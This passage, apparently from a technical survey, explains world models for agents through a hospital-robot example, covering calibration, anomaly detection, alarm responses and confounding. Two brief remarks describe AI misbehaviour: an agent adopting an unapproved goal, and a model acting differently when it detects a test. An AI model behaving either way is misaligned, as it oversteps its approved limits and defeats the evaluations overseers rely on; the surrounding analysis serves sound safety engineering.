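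The row also mixes two kinds of door. Say 7,000 of the forecasts were for ordinary doors, where 70 people stepped out, and 1,000 were for the ward kitchen at mealtimes, where 90 did. The forecast of 0.01 is right for ordinary doors but only a ninth of the true rate for the kitchen. Suppose that slowing down reduces the reward by 0.5 and prevents nine in ten of the close encounters that would happen at full speed. At an ordinary door, the expected reward is −0.50 for going on and −0.55 for slowing down, so the robot should go on. At the kitchen, it is −4.50 for going on and −0.95 for slowing down, so the robot should slow down, but it goes on because its forecast is still 0.01.

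An engineer who looked only at the table might raise every forecast of 0.01 to 0.02. The robot would then slow down at the kitchen, but also at the 7,000 ordinary doors where it had been right to go on. Wang and colleagues recommend checking calibration separately for each hazard, severity and horizon, the last because errors grow along a rollout.

Calibration alone isn't enough. Someone stepped out in about 5% of all cases, so a predictor that always answered 0.05 would be almost perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding what to do at a particular door. The Brier score penalises this. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The constant forecast scores 0.048, and the forecasts in the table score 0.040. An alarm doesn't need forecasts this good, because a conformal threshold can bound its false alarm rate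 even when the probabilities are inaccurate, provided new routine runs resemble the old ones.

### An audit of training by prediction

Several groups now train language-model agents to predict the results of their actions, hoping that this will help the agents act better. The usual evidence is that the agent solves more tasks after this training than before. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better prediction caused the improvement.

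Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 20,000 recorded steps from the household tasks of ALFWorld, and did the same for the science tasks of ScienceWorld. At each step, the model had to predict the next observation. It got a reward of 1 if its prediction was similar enough to a target text and 0 if not. In one run, the target was the actual next observation. In another, it was a real observation from a different step, so the training rewarded the model for predicting something that hadn't happened. In a third, there was no target and a coin toss decided the reward. The runs were otherwise identical.

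The researchers then had each agent attempt every task 64 times and used a separate language model to judge its predictions on 1,200 new steps. In ALFWorld, they tested the agents with and without a list of the currently possible actions in the prompt.

| Training in ALFWorld | Correct predictions | Success per attempt, with list | Tasks solved within 64 attempts, with list | Success per attempt, no list | Tasks solved within 64 attempts, no list |
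|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 0.02% | 1.1% |
| True outcomes | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 9.0% | 52.9% |
| Mismatched outcomes | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 14.5% | 70.8% |
| Coin toss | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 14.3% | 74.1% |

With the list, training on true outcomes raised success per attempt by 25.8 percentage points. Training on mismatched outcomes raised it by 23.1 points, even though it made the agent's predictions much worse than before. The coin toss raised it by 18.9 points. Without the list, the agent with the most accurate predictions did worst of the three trained agents.

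The pattern held for a second training method, in which a copy of the model that has seen the target guides the predictions word by word. Agents trained on true targets predicted correctly 59.1% of the time, compared with 43.8% for those trained on mismatched targets, but they succeeded in 29.3% and 26.7% of attempts respectively. In ScienceWorld the gap in prediction was much larger, 71.7% against 10.1%, but every agent succeeded in fewer than 2% of attempts, so those results are weaker evidence.

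If correct information wasn't responsible for most of the gain, part of it may have come from practice at thinking a step through and writing a usable command, although the audit doesn't isolate the cause. Before training, 63% of the agent's steps in ALFWorld (with the list) failed to produce an action that the game could carry out, and a quarter of its steps repeated earlier ones. After coin-toss training, these figures fell to 19.5% and 1.9%. The trained agents also changed their decisions more often while reasoning.

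The rewards mattered to some extent. When Che and colleagues shuffled the scores for true outcomes among the eight predictions the model had made for the same step, success per attempt fell from 37.3% to 28.4%. True outcomes also beat the coin toss by 6.9 points per attempt when the agent had the list. That advantage disappeared over many attempts, but it still matters for an agent that gets only one, such as a robot in a corridor full of patients.

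The team also tried coin-toss training on VisualWebArena, a set of website tasks, and the number solved within 64 attempts rose from 70 to 80 out of 201. They didn't train an agent on true outcomes there, so this shows only that coin-toss training helps in a third setting.

The audit is limited to small models from one family, and to agents that practised prediction during training but didn't consult a separate world model when choosing an action. The hospital robot does compare forecasts before it moves, and at the half-open door a single wrong forecast changed its choice. Che and colleagues also cite a study on Rubik's cubes in which models that represented the cube more accurately gained more from later training. So prediction may well help agents act, but comparing an agent before and after training can't establish that it does. A developer who wants to make that claim needs the control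 with mismatched outcomes, which requires one more training run.

### Realistic video and finished tasks

A more direct test is to let an agent choose its actions with a world model and count how often it succeeds. This test is called closed-loop because each action changes what the agent sees next. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses it in simulators. The agent proposes several plans, the world model generates what the agent would see under each one, and the agent carries out the plan with the best score, then starts again.

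In one task, the agent had to move around until it could identify a partly hidden object. It succeeded 50.3% of the time without a world model and 58.3% with Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning Wan2.1 on records of actions and the views that followed raised this to 62.6%. SVD, a generator about a tenth of the size, reached 61.0% after the same fine-tuning, which beat every open model that had not been fine-tuned. Runway's proprietary Gen4 reached 64.8% without fine-tuning. How closely the predicted view matched what the agent saw after moving was a better guide to success than how attractive the video looked, which was a poor one.

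World models helped much less when a robot arm had to handle objects. The best one raised success from 44.5% to 46.5%, which is four more successes in 200 attempts and could easily be luck. A weaker starting policy improved far more, from 24.0% to 44.7%, so the benefit also depends on how good the agent already is.

*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 measures of video quality into one score for each of 14 models. The score had a correlation of 0.825 with human ratings of the videos, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but only 0.360 with the models' success at planning a robot's actions. The second figure is rough because it covers only six models. None of the six planned well. Their best success rates were 20% at adjusting a bottle and 35% at ringing a bell, compared with 77% and 66% for an ordinary robot policy.

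*MiraBench* (2026) illustrates how a generated video can look good even when the robot in it fails its task. Raters judged the motion good or excellent in 60.4% of 210 generated robot videos, but gave only 20.9% that grade for making sense overall. In some, the robot moved smoothly but its gripper never went towards the object.

Developers also use world models to test policies without a real robot, but these tests tend to overestimate how often a policy succeeds. Both models that Shang and colleagues used this way gave higher success rates than the simulator did. *ProWorld* (2026) describes a world model whose estimates have a correlation of 0.95 with real success rates over 12 pairs of policy and task, but it still overestimates the success of weak policies. By the paper's fitted line, a policy that actually succeeds 10% of the time would score about 19%, or about 26% if the training data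 had contained no failures. A hospital that tested new policies in its robot's own world model would overestimate the worst ones most.

### What a safety case would need

A high success rate wouldn't be enough to decide whether the robot may work among patients. Engineers in safety-critical industries make that kind of decision using a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and place. Zou (2026) explains in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* why prediction alone isn't enough for a safety case. Zou wants a world model to support explicit reasoning about assumptions, uncertainty, causes, acceptable behaviour and operating limits. Today's world models usually leave most of these to other parts of the system.

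Current tests are closest to adequate for checking whether a model's stated uncertainty is accurate. Calibration tests are well established, and engineers can run them separately for each hazard. But they lack data, because the hazards that matter most have the fewest recordings.

Tests only partly check whether a model has learned causes. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of predicted and actual views checks that the forecast responds correctly to the agent's own movements. Zou asks for more, because a safety case must establish what happens to a particular robot when visibility drops or a sensor degrades, and a model may have learned only that collisions are more common in poor visibility. Testers could dim the lights or cover a camera in a simulator and compare the result with the forecast, but the two closed-loop benchmarks above instead score how well an agent does its tasks.

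Those benchmarks don't settle what counts as acceptable behaviour either. Some others record harm separately from reward, and Wang and colleagues name Safety-Gymnasium as one of them. But its designers chose what to penalise, so a hospital would have to write its own list and include oxygen tubes.

The demands on assumptions and operating limits are largely unmet. The robot's safety case might assume dry floors, working lights and no more than four people in a corridor. None of the tests described here shows that a world model can detect when such an assumption no longer holds and work out the consequences. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different kind of world model for this purpose. It describes the conditions for safe operation in a form that engineers can read and a computer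 can check.

Evidence gathered on the old version of the learned model may also no longer apply after an update. Wang and colleagues recommend testing the old and new versions on the same fixed scenarios before release. The DCE test suits this well, with the old version as M and the new one as M′. It needs no new trials in the corridor, and it gives engineers a short list of situations in which the updated robot would act differently.

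## Detecting non-routine situations and responding to them

The hospital robot's safety case might assume dry floors, but a burst pipe can make them wet. An anomaly detector can catch this without a rule about water, because it learns from routine trips and raises an alarm when a new trip differs from them. The robot then has to respond, and stopping isn't always safe.

### From routine runs to an alarm

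Engineers build such a detector in five steps:

1. Train the predictor on routine runs only. For the hospital robot, a run is one five-minute trip.
2. Give every step of a new run an anomaly score, which rises as the step looks less routine.
3. Take the highest score in each run, called its peak.
4. Set an alarm threshold from the peaks of routine runs kept out of training.
5. Decide what the robot should do when a score passes the threshold.

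A five-minute trip has 300 one-second steps, and each could set off a false alarm. If the chance were 0.1% per step and the steps were independent, 26% of routine trips would produce an alarm. Working with peaks controls the false alarm rate for a whole trip, the rate that matters to the staff who deal with the alarms.

It's hard to be sure that the training runs were routine. Bogdoll, Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Potential of World Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, warn that large sets of real recordings contain unlabelled anomalies, and that a detector can learn to treat these as normal. If someone wedged a fire door open throughout the month of recording, the robot won't report an open fire door, and it may raise an alarm when somebody shuts it. Bogdoll and colleagues conclude that defining normality precisely requires full control over the training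 data, but engineers have that control only in a simulator, not in a hospital.

### Three anomaly scores

Prediction error is the distance between the forecast and the sensor readings that follow. The model's uncertainty is the spread of the forecast, so a program can compute it before the observation arrives. Improbability is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast assigned to the observation, which also appears in the training loss.

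These scores can disagree completely. Suppose the predictor forecasts how far to the side of the robot's path something will be in one second. A porter ahead is equally likely to turn left or right, so the forecast has two peaks, 50 cm either side of the path, each with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The forecast's average is 0 cm, straight ahead. In another corridor, the predictor forecasts that a parked trolley will stay where it is, also with a standard deviation of 5 cm.

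| What happens | Prediction error | Model's uncertainty | Improbability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The porter turns left (routine) | 50 cm | 50 cm | 3.2 |
| The porter collapses straight ahead | 0 cm | 50 cm | 52.5 |
| The parked trolley rolls 20 cm | 20 cm | 5 cm | 10.5 |

The porter's ordinary turn is the strangest of the three events when measured by prediction error, and his collapse is the most normal. Uncertainty doesn't depend on what he does, so it is the same whether he turns or collapses. Only improbability is higher for both anomalies than for the routine turn.

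That result depends on the predictor having learned that there are two humps. If it had learned a single broad hump centred on the path, it would rate the collapse as the most likely outcome. Such mistakes do occur in practice. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models trained to estimate probabilities can assign high probabilities to anomalous data.

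### Setting the threshold

A conformal threshold is an alarm level that bounds the false alarm rate under a stated assumption. Engineers collect N routine runs that they didn't use in training, sort their peaks from lowest to highest, and use the k-th peak as the threshold, where

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

Here α is the target false alarm rate and the brackets mean "round up". With 19 runs and a 5% target, k = 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 peaks. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used these numbers for each task in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*.

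If a new routine trip is like the other 19, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the highest. This argument requires the runs to be exchangeable, which means that the 20 runs would have been just as probable in any other order. It doesn't require accurate forecasts or scores with a particular distribution. Successive seconds of one trip aren't exchangeable because each resembles the one before, and Ward and colleagues point out that using a single number per run avoids this problem. But changes between runs, such as worn hardware or a drifting sensor, still violate exchangeability.

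The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 19 trips that the engineers might have collected. If they collected 19 calm ones, the threshold will be too low. About one set in seven gives an actual false alarm rate above 10% (0.9^19 = 0.135). With 199 trips and the same target, the threshold is the 190th lowest peak, and the actual rate stays much closer to 5%.

The calibration runs should come from the policy that will control the robot. Huang and colleagues compared their policy's successful runs with a human expert's demonstrations, and found that the policy's median peaks were 2.2% to 8.4% lower and varied less. A threshold based on the expert's demonstrations would probably have been too high and missed more failures.

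A sound threshold limits only false alarms, so even a score made of random numbers would satisfy the conformal bound. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) explains that a similar guarantee about catching failures would require examples of failures.

Teams also simplify the rule's calculation, as in *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026), which describes its error level as approximate. In its tests, the system flagged between 0.2% and 3% of routine steps at a nominal level of 5%, and only 10% to 15% at 99%. Engineers therefore need to count the alarms on a further set of routine runs before relying on the nominal figure.

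### Tests on robots

Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, used prediction error to detect anomalies. They kept DreamerV3's world model running after it had helped to train the policy, when developers usually discard it. At every step the model predicted the next 16 steps, and they averaged the difference between these predictions and what happened. In one simulation, a two-legged figure walked normally for 500 steps, until they raised gravity by 50%. The figure dropped to its knees and kept tripping as it tried to get up, and the error rose with each fall.

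In another demonstration, the researchers hit a 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick as it flew from corner to corner of a one-metre square. The error peaked when the broomstick struck and fell back once the quadcopter had steadied itself. The paper gives no detection or false alarm rates for these demonstrations, and it reports that some changes could not be distinguished from noise in the average error.

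Two 2026 studies did measure those rates. Ward and colleagues recorded a technician remotely steering a two-armed robot as it handled cables in a data centre. The main failure was a dropped cable. They trained their world model on routine recordings and set the alarm threshold to give a 15% false alarm rate. Huang and colleagues tested a surgical robot on four practice tasks, such as picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post. Two tasks were in simulation and two were on real hardware. Their test set had 320 failed runs, covering 20 kinds of failure, and 80 successful ones.

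The table gives the results for each score. The surgical figures come from a camera on the robot's wrist. The score in the last row measures only how unusual the current observation is, without using the forecast.

| Score | Surgical robot: failures detected | Surgical robot: false alarms | Two-armed robot: failures detected | Two-armed robot: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 19.7% | 7.5% | 87.5% | 11.7% |
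| Model's uncertainty | 4.1% | 0.0% | 95.1% | 12.1% |
| Improbability, given the forecast | 95.6% | 2.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Improbability, ignoring the forecast | 61.9% | 2.5% | 91.3% | 13.2% |

The model's uncertainty did best on one robot and worst on the other. Ward and colleagues expect it to beat prediction error because an anomalous situation can match the forecast by chance. Huang and colleagues argue the opposite, that uncertainty doesn't account for what actually happened, while prediction error penalises harmless variation. The porter shows that both arguments are correct, so we can't use them to determine which effect is larger on a given robot.

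The surgical study is much stronger evidence, because Ward and colleagues tested on only nine failed runs and seven routine ones at a time. With so few runs, the gap between 95.1% and 87.5% amounts to less than one failure. However, Huang and colleagues had to adapt the uncertainty score to a different type of model, estimating it from 16 sampled forecasts, so they didn't test quite the same score. It makes sense for a team with a new robot to try all of these scores, since doing so takes little extra work once the world model exists.

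One advantage of uncertainty is that it can give early warning. In one recording, Ward and colleagues saw it rise rapidly while the robot was still holding a cable it later dropped. It also rose during grasp attempts that the operator then abandoned. These weren't failures, but they were rare in the training data.

Huang and colleagues computed improbability with flow matching, a method in which a network learns to turn random noise into a realistic sample through a series of small changes. Their network receives the last four latent states and the next four actions, and generates the latent state that should follow. The program scores a real observation by running the network backwards, which turns the observation into noise. The score is the squared distance between this noise and the centre of the noise distribution, and it is higher for anomalous observations than for routine ones. Detection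 fell from 95.6% to 83.4% when the actions were left out of the input.

The headline figures for this method need some qualification:

- They come from a single training run. Across four runs with different random starting points, the averages were 93.4% detection and 4.7% false alarms.
- The 2.5% false alarm rate is two alarms in 80 runs, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 8.7%.
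- The researchers caused 230 of the 320 failures on purpose, for instance by making the gripper open. The detector caught 98.7% of those, but only 87.8% of the 90 that arose naturally.
- With a fixed camera that viewed the whole workspace, the same method caught only 46.2% of failures.

Detection also took time, with a mean delay of 0.98 seconds between the start of a failure and the alarm. The delay ranged from 0.07 seconds for simulated blood on the lens to 3.44 seconds for a needle that started in an unfamiliar position. At one metre per second, the hospital robot would cover almost a metre during the mean delay, almost twice the half-metre limit around people, so it needs an emergency brake as well.

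### Longer tasks

The surgical detector examines eight steps at a time, which may be too few to detect a long task slowly going wrong. What counts as normal also depends on the stage of the task. A box on a table is normal before the robot picks it up, a sign of failure just after the robot should have lifted it, and normal again once the robot has put it down.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, built a detector for tasks like this. It uses V-JEPA 2 to predict the features that should follow from the robot's next actions. A small network then reads the whole sequence of predictions so far and outputs a failure score between 0 and 1. Unlike the detectors above, this network learns from runs labelled as successes or failures, so it needs examples of failure. Each label covers a whole run, so nobody has to mark when things went wrong. The threshold for the score comes from successful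 runs and changes during the task.

In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged, so random guessing scores 0.5. The separation score (ROC-AUC) is the chance that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one. It doesn't depend on the threshold.

| Benchmark | Average steps | Foresight's balanced accuracy | Foresight's separation score | Best rival's separation score |
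|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 253 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 8,557 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

The balanced accuracies somewhat overstate performance, because Zhang and colleagues tried several target false alarm rates and reported the best result for each benchmark. The best result on BEHAVIOR-1K, the longest benchmark, came from a target of 20%, which could mean 40 false alarms a day in the hospital. On separation, Foresight only narrowly leads the rival methods on the two longer benchmarks, and it slightly trails three of those methods on the shortest.

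Foresight also transferred unevenly between policies. A detector trained on runs of the policy π0.5 worked well on a simpler policy, ACT, with a separation score of 0.94. A detector trained on ACT scored 0.56 on π0.5, close to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 sometimes recovers from a mistake, for example by going back for a toy it missed, and that a detector trained only on ACT may classify the recovery as a failure. If so, a hospital that upgrades its robot's policy may get false alarms from the old detector when the new policy recovers from mistakes.

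### How many alarms are real

Suppose that 2 of the hospital robot's 200 daily trips go wrong, and that its detector catches 95% of failures but also raises a false alarm on 5% of normal trips. It raises 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 real alarms a day and 0.05 × 198 = 9.9 false ones, so only 16% of its alarms are real. The table repeats this calculation for other detectors, including the surgical one if its rates were the same in the hospital.

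| Detector | Failures detected | False alarm rate | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 95% | 5% | 1.9 | 9.9 | 16% |
| Huang and colleagues, average of four training runs | 93.4% | 4.7% | 1.9 | 9.3 | 17% |
| Huang and colleagues, main model | 95.6% | 2.5% | 1.9 | 5.0 | 28% |
| Low false alarm rate, same detection | 95% | 0.5% | 1.9 | 1.0 | 66% |
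| Low false alarm rate, reduced detection | 60% | 0.5% | 1.2 | 1.0 | 55% |

Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5% helps far more than any further improvement in detection could. But engineers usually reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, which also causes more failures to be missed. If the detection rate fell to 60%, most alarms would still be real, but the robot would miss 0.8 failures a day instead of 0.1.

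A 0.5% target also requires more data: at least 199 routine runs, because the conformal rule can't guarantee a rate below 1/(N + 1) with N runs. The robot makes that many trips in about a day, but two of each day's trips go wrong, and somebody has to find and remove them. With only 199 runs, the threshold is the highest peak in the set, so one overlooked failure could raise it enough to hide similar failures later.

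Another option is to check each alarm with a second test. Suppose the second test confirms 90% of real alarms and 10% of false ones. The 5% detector would then produce 1.7 real alarms and 1.0 false ones a day, so 63% would be real. This assumes that the two tests err independently, which is unlikely if both rely on the same dirty camera.

Römer and colleagues tried such a combination. One signal measures how unfamiliar the robot's observation is. The other measures how scattered the policy's proposed actions are, since a policy that samples many different movements for the same scene may not have learned what to do there. Neither signal is enough alone. For example, a policy can often handle an unfamiliar scene, and their tests included many such scenes, including some with blocks of a new size.

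With one type of threshold, raising an alarm only when both signals were present caught 72% of failures and gave false alarms in 16% of successful runs. Accepting either signal caught 98% of failures but gave false alarms in 82% of successful runs. Both false alarm rates exceed the 1% to 10% targets, at least partly because the conformal guarantee doesn't cover scenes that differ from the calibration runs. Römer and colleagues still suggest accepting either signal when a failure could endanger people. In the hospital, that makes sense only if the robot's response to an alarm is minor, such as slowing down for a few seconds.

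### Noise, drift and failures that look routine

Some places are hard to predict however good the model is. Suppose the robot's forecasts of where people will be are often off by 40 cm in the lobby at visiting time, but never by more than 5 cm in a ward corridor at night. A single error threshold for both places has to be above 40 cm to avoid constant false alarms, so the robot would not report a trolley that rolls 20 cm in the ward corridor.

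In one of Domberg and Schildbach's simulations, a robot arm picked up a ball, with a peak error of about 1.5, and then held it still, with an error of about 0.4. The researchers then changed the gearing of the elbow so that it turned three times as far as before. The error more than doubled, to about 1.0, and the ball bounced around violently in the arm's hand. The fault is obvious on a graph, but a threshold based on the peak errors of routine runs would have been at least 1.5 and would have missed it. The error for the elbow's speed alone showed the fault clearly, so monitoring each variable separately would have helped.

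Engineers can also set different thresholds for different places or stages of a task, but this needs more calibration runs. For example, to keep the total false alarm rate at 5% with one threshold for the lobby and another for the wards, they could set a target of 2.5% for each, which takes at least 39 runs. When Huang and colleagues let the threshold vary over time, false alarms fell from 2.5% to zero, but detection also fell, from 95.6% to 87.5%.

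With slow drift, such as brake wear that makes the robot stop 0.1 cm later each day, a fixed threshold will eventually produce more and more false alarms. Ward and colleagues suggest recalibrating during long deployments. But if engineers retrain the predictor and reset the threshold every night on the latest routine trips, the detector adapts to the wear and may never raise an alarm, even though the robot stops 10 cm later after 100 days. Running the original detector alongside the updated one would reveal the drift.

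Something similar can happen within a single run. Huang and colleagues note that if the recent past is already abnormal, the forecast starts from an abnormal state, so what follows may look normal. When a needle started in an unfamiliar position, their fixed-camera detector detected only 3 of 20 failures, while the score that doesn't use the forecast detected 19.

Failures are hardest to detect when every step looks routine. If the robot delivers a blood sample to the wrong ward, it drives normally, the doors open normally and the nurse takes the sample, so predicting the next second doesn't reveal the mistake. The detector also misses anything that depends on information the encoder has discarded, such as the presence of an oxygen tube on the floor.

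Rolland and colleagues studied robots that grasped the wrong object, did things in the wrong order or put an item in the wrong place. Their system tracks every object and its distance and direction from the others. They compared two ways of scoring a run: a neural network that predicts where the objects will go next, and a direct comparison with expert demonstrations, which needs no training. On a scale where a perfect detector gets 1, the direct comparison scored 0.81 on both of their datasets, while the predictor scored 0.62 and 0.65. The predictor was competitive only when the robot sorted waste on a moving conveyor belt, where the objects' positions change constantly.

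A learned predictor isn't always the best basis for an alarm. When engineers know what a correct result looks like, they can check for it directly. For example, a barcode scan at the ward would catch the misdelivered sample. Huang and colleagues similarly point out that a simple check can detect a frozen camera without a world model.

### Choosing a response

Most of this research stops at detecting the anomaly. Huang and colleagues state that their system doesn't handle recovery. Domberg and Schildbach mention an emergency stop as one possible response, and Römer and colleagues list human intervention, switching to a safe fallback, and asking an expert to demonstrate the task.

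Whether an agent can safely stop depends on where it is and what it is doing. Stopping is a sensible default for a robot in a wide corridor, but a quadcopter that cuts its motors falls, and a software agent that halts while moving a database may leave two incomplete copies. If the hospital robot stopped in the doorway of a lift, it could hold up a patient's bed in an emergency.

Suppose the penalty for blocking an emergency bed is 200. Before staff arrive, a stopped robot has a 0.001 chance of doing so in a ward corridor and a 0.05 chance in the lift doorway. Instead of stopping, the robot can creep to the nearest parking bay, with a 0.02 chance of a close encounter (penalty 50) if the alarm is false and a 0.30 chance if it is real. With the 5% detector, 16% of alarms are real, so creeping has an expected reward of −50 × (0.84 × 0.02 + 0.16 × 0.30) = −3.2.

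| Place | Stop | Creep to a bay, 16% of alarms real | Creep to a bay, 66% of alarms real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward corridor | −0.2 | −3.2 | −10.2 |
| Lift doorway | −10.0 | −3.2 | −10.2 |

In the ward corridor, the robot should stop at every alarm. In the lift doorway, it should creep away if most alarms are false. Once 66% of alarms are real, stopping and creeping away are almost equally good there, because an alarm is then much more likely to mean that the robot can't drive safely. Engineers who improve a detector should therefore also review how the robot responds to its alarms.

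A fallback also has to work when the main system fails. If the camera's images set off the alarm, the robot should move slowly, using its laser scanner and a simple rule, such as stopping for anything within a metre. A safety filter, which checks each action before the robot carries it out, could enforce that rule.

Asking a person makes sense when it's unclear what the alarm means. Domberg and Schildbach stress that a prediction error doesn't measure danger. In a car, for example, a sideways error is more serious than one in the direction of travel, because the driver can't correct it as directly. The robot can help by showing which forecast failed and where, since "the left wheel is turning too slowly" is more useful to a technician than "anomaly". If each alarm takes three minutes to handle, the 5% detector uses 35 minutes of staff time a day and the 0.5% detector about 9. The robot also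 needs a default action for when nobody answers, which may well be going to the parking bay.

In goal-driven autonomy, an agent compares its expectations with what it observes, looks for an explanation when they differ, and may then set itself a new goal. A hospital robot that finds a corridor flooded might back out and report the leak before looking for another way to the ward. *Self Monitoring, Goal Driven Autonomy Agents* (Dannenhauer, 2016) describes earlier work on expectations for agents in real-time strategy games, and a plan to extend the idea to anomalies in an agent's own reasoning and planning. The robot could then notice, for example, that it is taking ten times longer than usual to plan a route.

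This flexibility is risky because the agent may adopt a new goal that nobody approved. A robot that decided to clear the flooded corridor might push medical equipment out of the way. Engineers can restrict the robot to approved goals, such as reporting, retreating and waiting, but these won't suit every anomaly.

A model that can recognise non-routine situations may also be able to distinguish tests from real use. If it behaves differently in the two, good test results are weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

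## Forecasting what an action will do

Before the robot goes through a door, it needs to forecast what will happen if it does, but its training records show what happened when somebody decided to go through. If that person knew something the robot doesn't, the result for the robot could be very different.

### Actions in the records and actions of one's own

Suppose human operators steered the robot by remote control on its first 1,000 visits to a ward. The ward is quiet half the time. The way to the beds is clear 98% of the time when the ward is quiet and 40% of the time when it is busy. The operators could see through a window whether the ward was busy, and they sent the robot in 90% of the time when it was quiet and 10% of the time when it was busy.

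| Ward | Visits | Operators entered | Way clear after entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 500 | 450 | 441 |
| Busy | 500 | 50 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 461 |

The way was clear after 461 of the 500 entries, or 92%. If the records don't include whether the ward was busy, a predictor trained on them will forecast a 92% chance of a clear way after entering, and it will look well calibrated on any held-out part of the same records. When the robot takes over, it can't see through the window and always enters, so it finds the way clear in 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 40% = 69% of cases. The ward hasn't changed, but entering no longer indicates that it is quiet, as it did when operators made the decision.

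An error of this size can change what the robot should do. Suppose a blocked entry carries a penalty of 10 and asking a nurse first carries a penalty of 2. With a 92% chance that the entry isn't blocked, entering has an expected penalty of 0.8, so the robot goes in. At 69%, the expected penalty is 3.1, so it should have asked first.

Statisticians call the state of the ward a confounder, because it influences both the action and the outcome. They write P(clear | enter) for the 92% and P(clear | do(enter)) for the 69%, where "do" marks an intervention, an action the agent chooses itself. More records from the same operators don't help, because even a million visits would still give 92%.

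The best remedy is to record the hidden cause and let the robot observe it too. With a camera at the window, the robot can forecast 98% for a quiet ward and 40% for a busy one, and so choose better than it could from any single average.

If the robot can't have the camera but the ward kept a log of busy hours, engineers can adjust the forecast. They weight each success rate by how often the ward is in that state overall, rather than by how often it was in that state when the operators entered:

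P(clear | do(enter)) = Σ P(clear | enter, ward state) × P(ward state)

This gives the correct 69%. But the figure for busy wards comes from only 50 entries, and if the operators had never entered a busy ward, there would be no data for the adjustment. The formula also corrects only for causes that somebody logged.

An experiment can estimate how often entering leads to a collision without using the log. If a coin toss decides whether the robot enters, its entries no longer depend on the state of the ward. With 200 random entries, the estimate would usually fall within about 6 percentage points of the true rate, which is roughly as precise as the adjusted estimate from all 1,000 recorded visits. But in about 62 of those 200 entries the robot would run into people or equipment, so a hospital might well refuse.

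Even without any of these remedies, the records limit what the true rate can be. In 461 of the 1,000 visits, an operator entered and the way was clear. In the 500 visits without an entry, the way could have been clear every time or never, so the true rate is between 46% and 96%. Bellot, Richens and Everitt, in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive bounds for the related problem of predicting what a competent AI agent will do in changed surroundings from only a record of its past behaviour.

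### Models that take their own actions for evidence

A sequence model, such as a language model, predicts each item in a series from the items before it. Engineers can turn one into an agent by training it on records of an expert and then carrying out each action it predicts. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) describe how this goes wrong even if the model has learned the records perfectly.

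The paper's smallest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The records come from an expert who knows where the prize is, so every opened box in them contains a prize. The model has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then treats that choice as if the expert had made it and predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize, although the correct probability is still one half.

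Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion and distinguish it from the confounding that distorts estimates made from records. In self-delusion, the model's estimates are fine, but it makes a mistake while acting. In the ward example, both errors lead to the same forecast. A model that generates "enter" and then conditions on it raises its probability of a quiet ward from 50% to 90%, because 450 of the operators' 500 entries were to quiet wards, and so it forecasts 92%.

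The delusion also distorts what the model learns afterwards. Suppose the robot enters and finds the way blocked. The chance that the ward is quiet should fall from 50% to 3%. Because the model starts from the mistaken 90%, its estimate falls only to 23%, and the robot may go on planning for a quiet ward.

Engineers can prevent the delusion by treating the agent's past actions as interventions and only its observations as evidence. In the ward example, the agent would keep its estimate at 50% after choosing to enter, then update it on what the sensors pick up inside. To apply this method in general, engineers have to know which variables influence which. If choosing a box caused the prize to appear in it, for example, the agent's certainty would be justified. The distinction between interventions and evidence also doesn't matter when the agent can observe everything that guided the expert,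 so a camera at the window would remove both the delusion and the confounding.

Some agents are more vulnerable to this error than they appear. One popular design assumes that the task will succeed and predicts what the expert did in such cases. Of the operators' 461 successful entries, 441 were to quiet wards, so assuming success makes the model about 96% sure that the ward is quiet. Language-model agents face a similar risk whenever they treat their own earlier statements as facts. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined fast-food assistant that keeps announcing cheeseburgers even though the customer repeatedly corrects the order to tacos.

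### Preconditions and effects

Many planning programs describe an action with two lists: preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take the action, and effects, which are the changes it makes. For example, "enter the lift" might have the preconditions that the robot is in the lobby and the door is open, and the effect that the robot is in the lift. A planner can chain such descriptions into a long plan, and a person can read them.

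Writing them by hand is notoriously hard, so researchers learn them from recorded runs. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, started from cases where a failed action is unacceptable and the agent can't experiment. Their method, which later work calls safe action model learning, takes the most cautious reading of the records:

- Anything that was true every time the action succeeded counts as a precondition.
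- Anything that changed in at least one run counts as an effect.

Suppose there are two records of the robot entering the lift.

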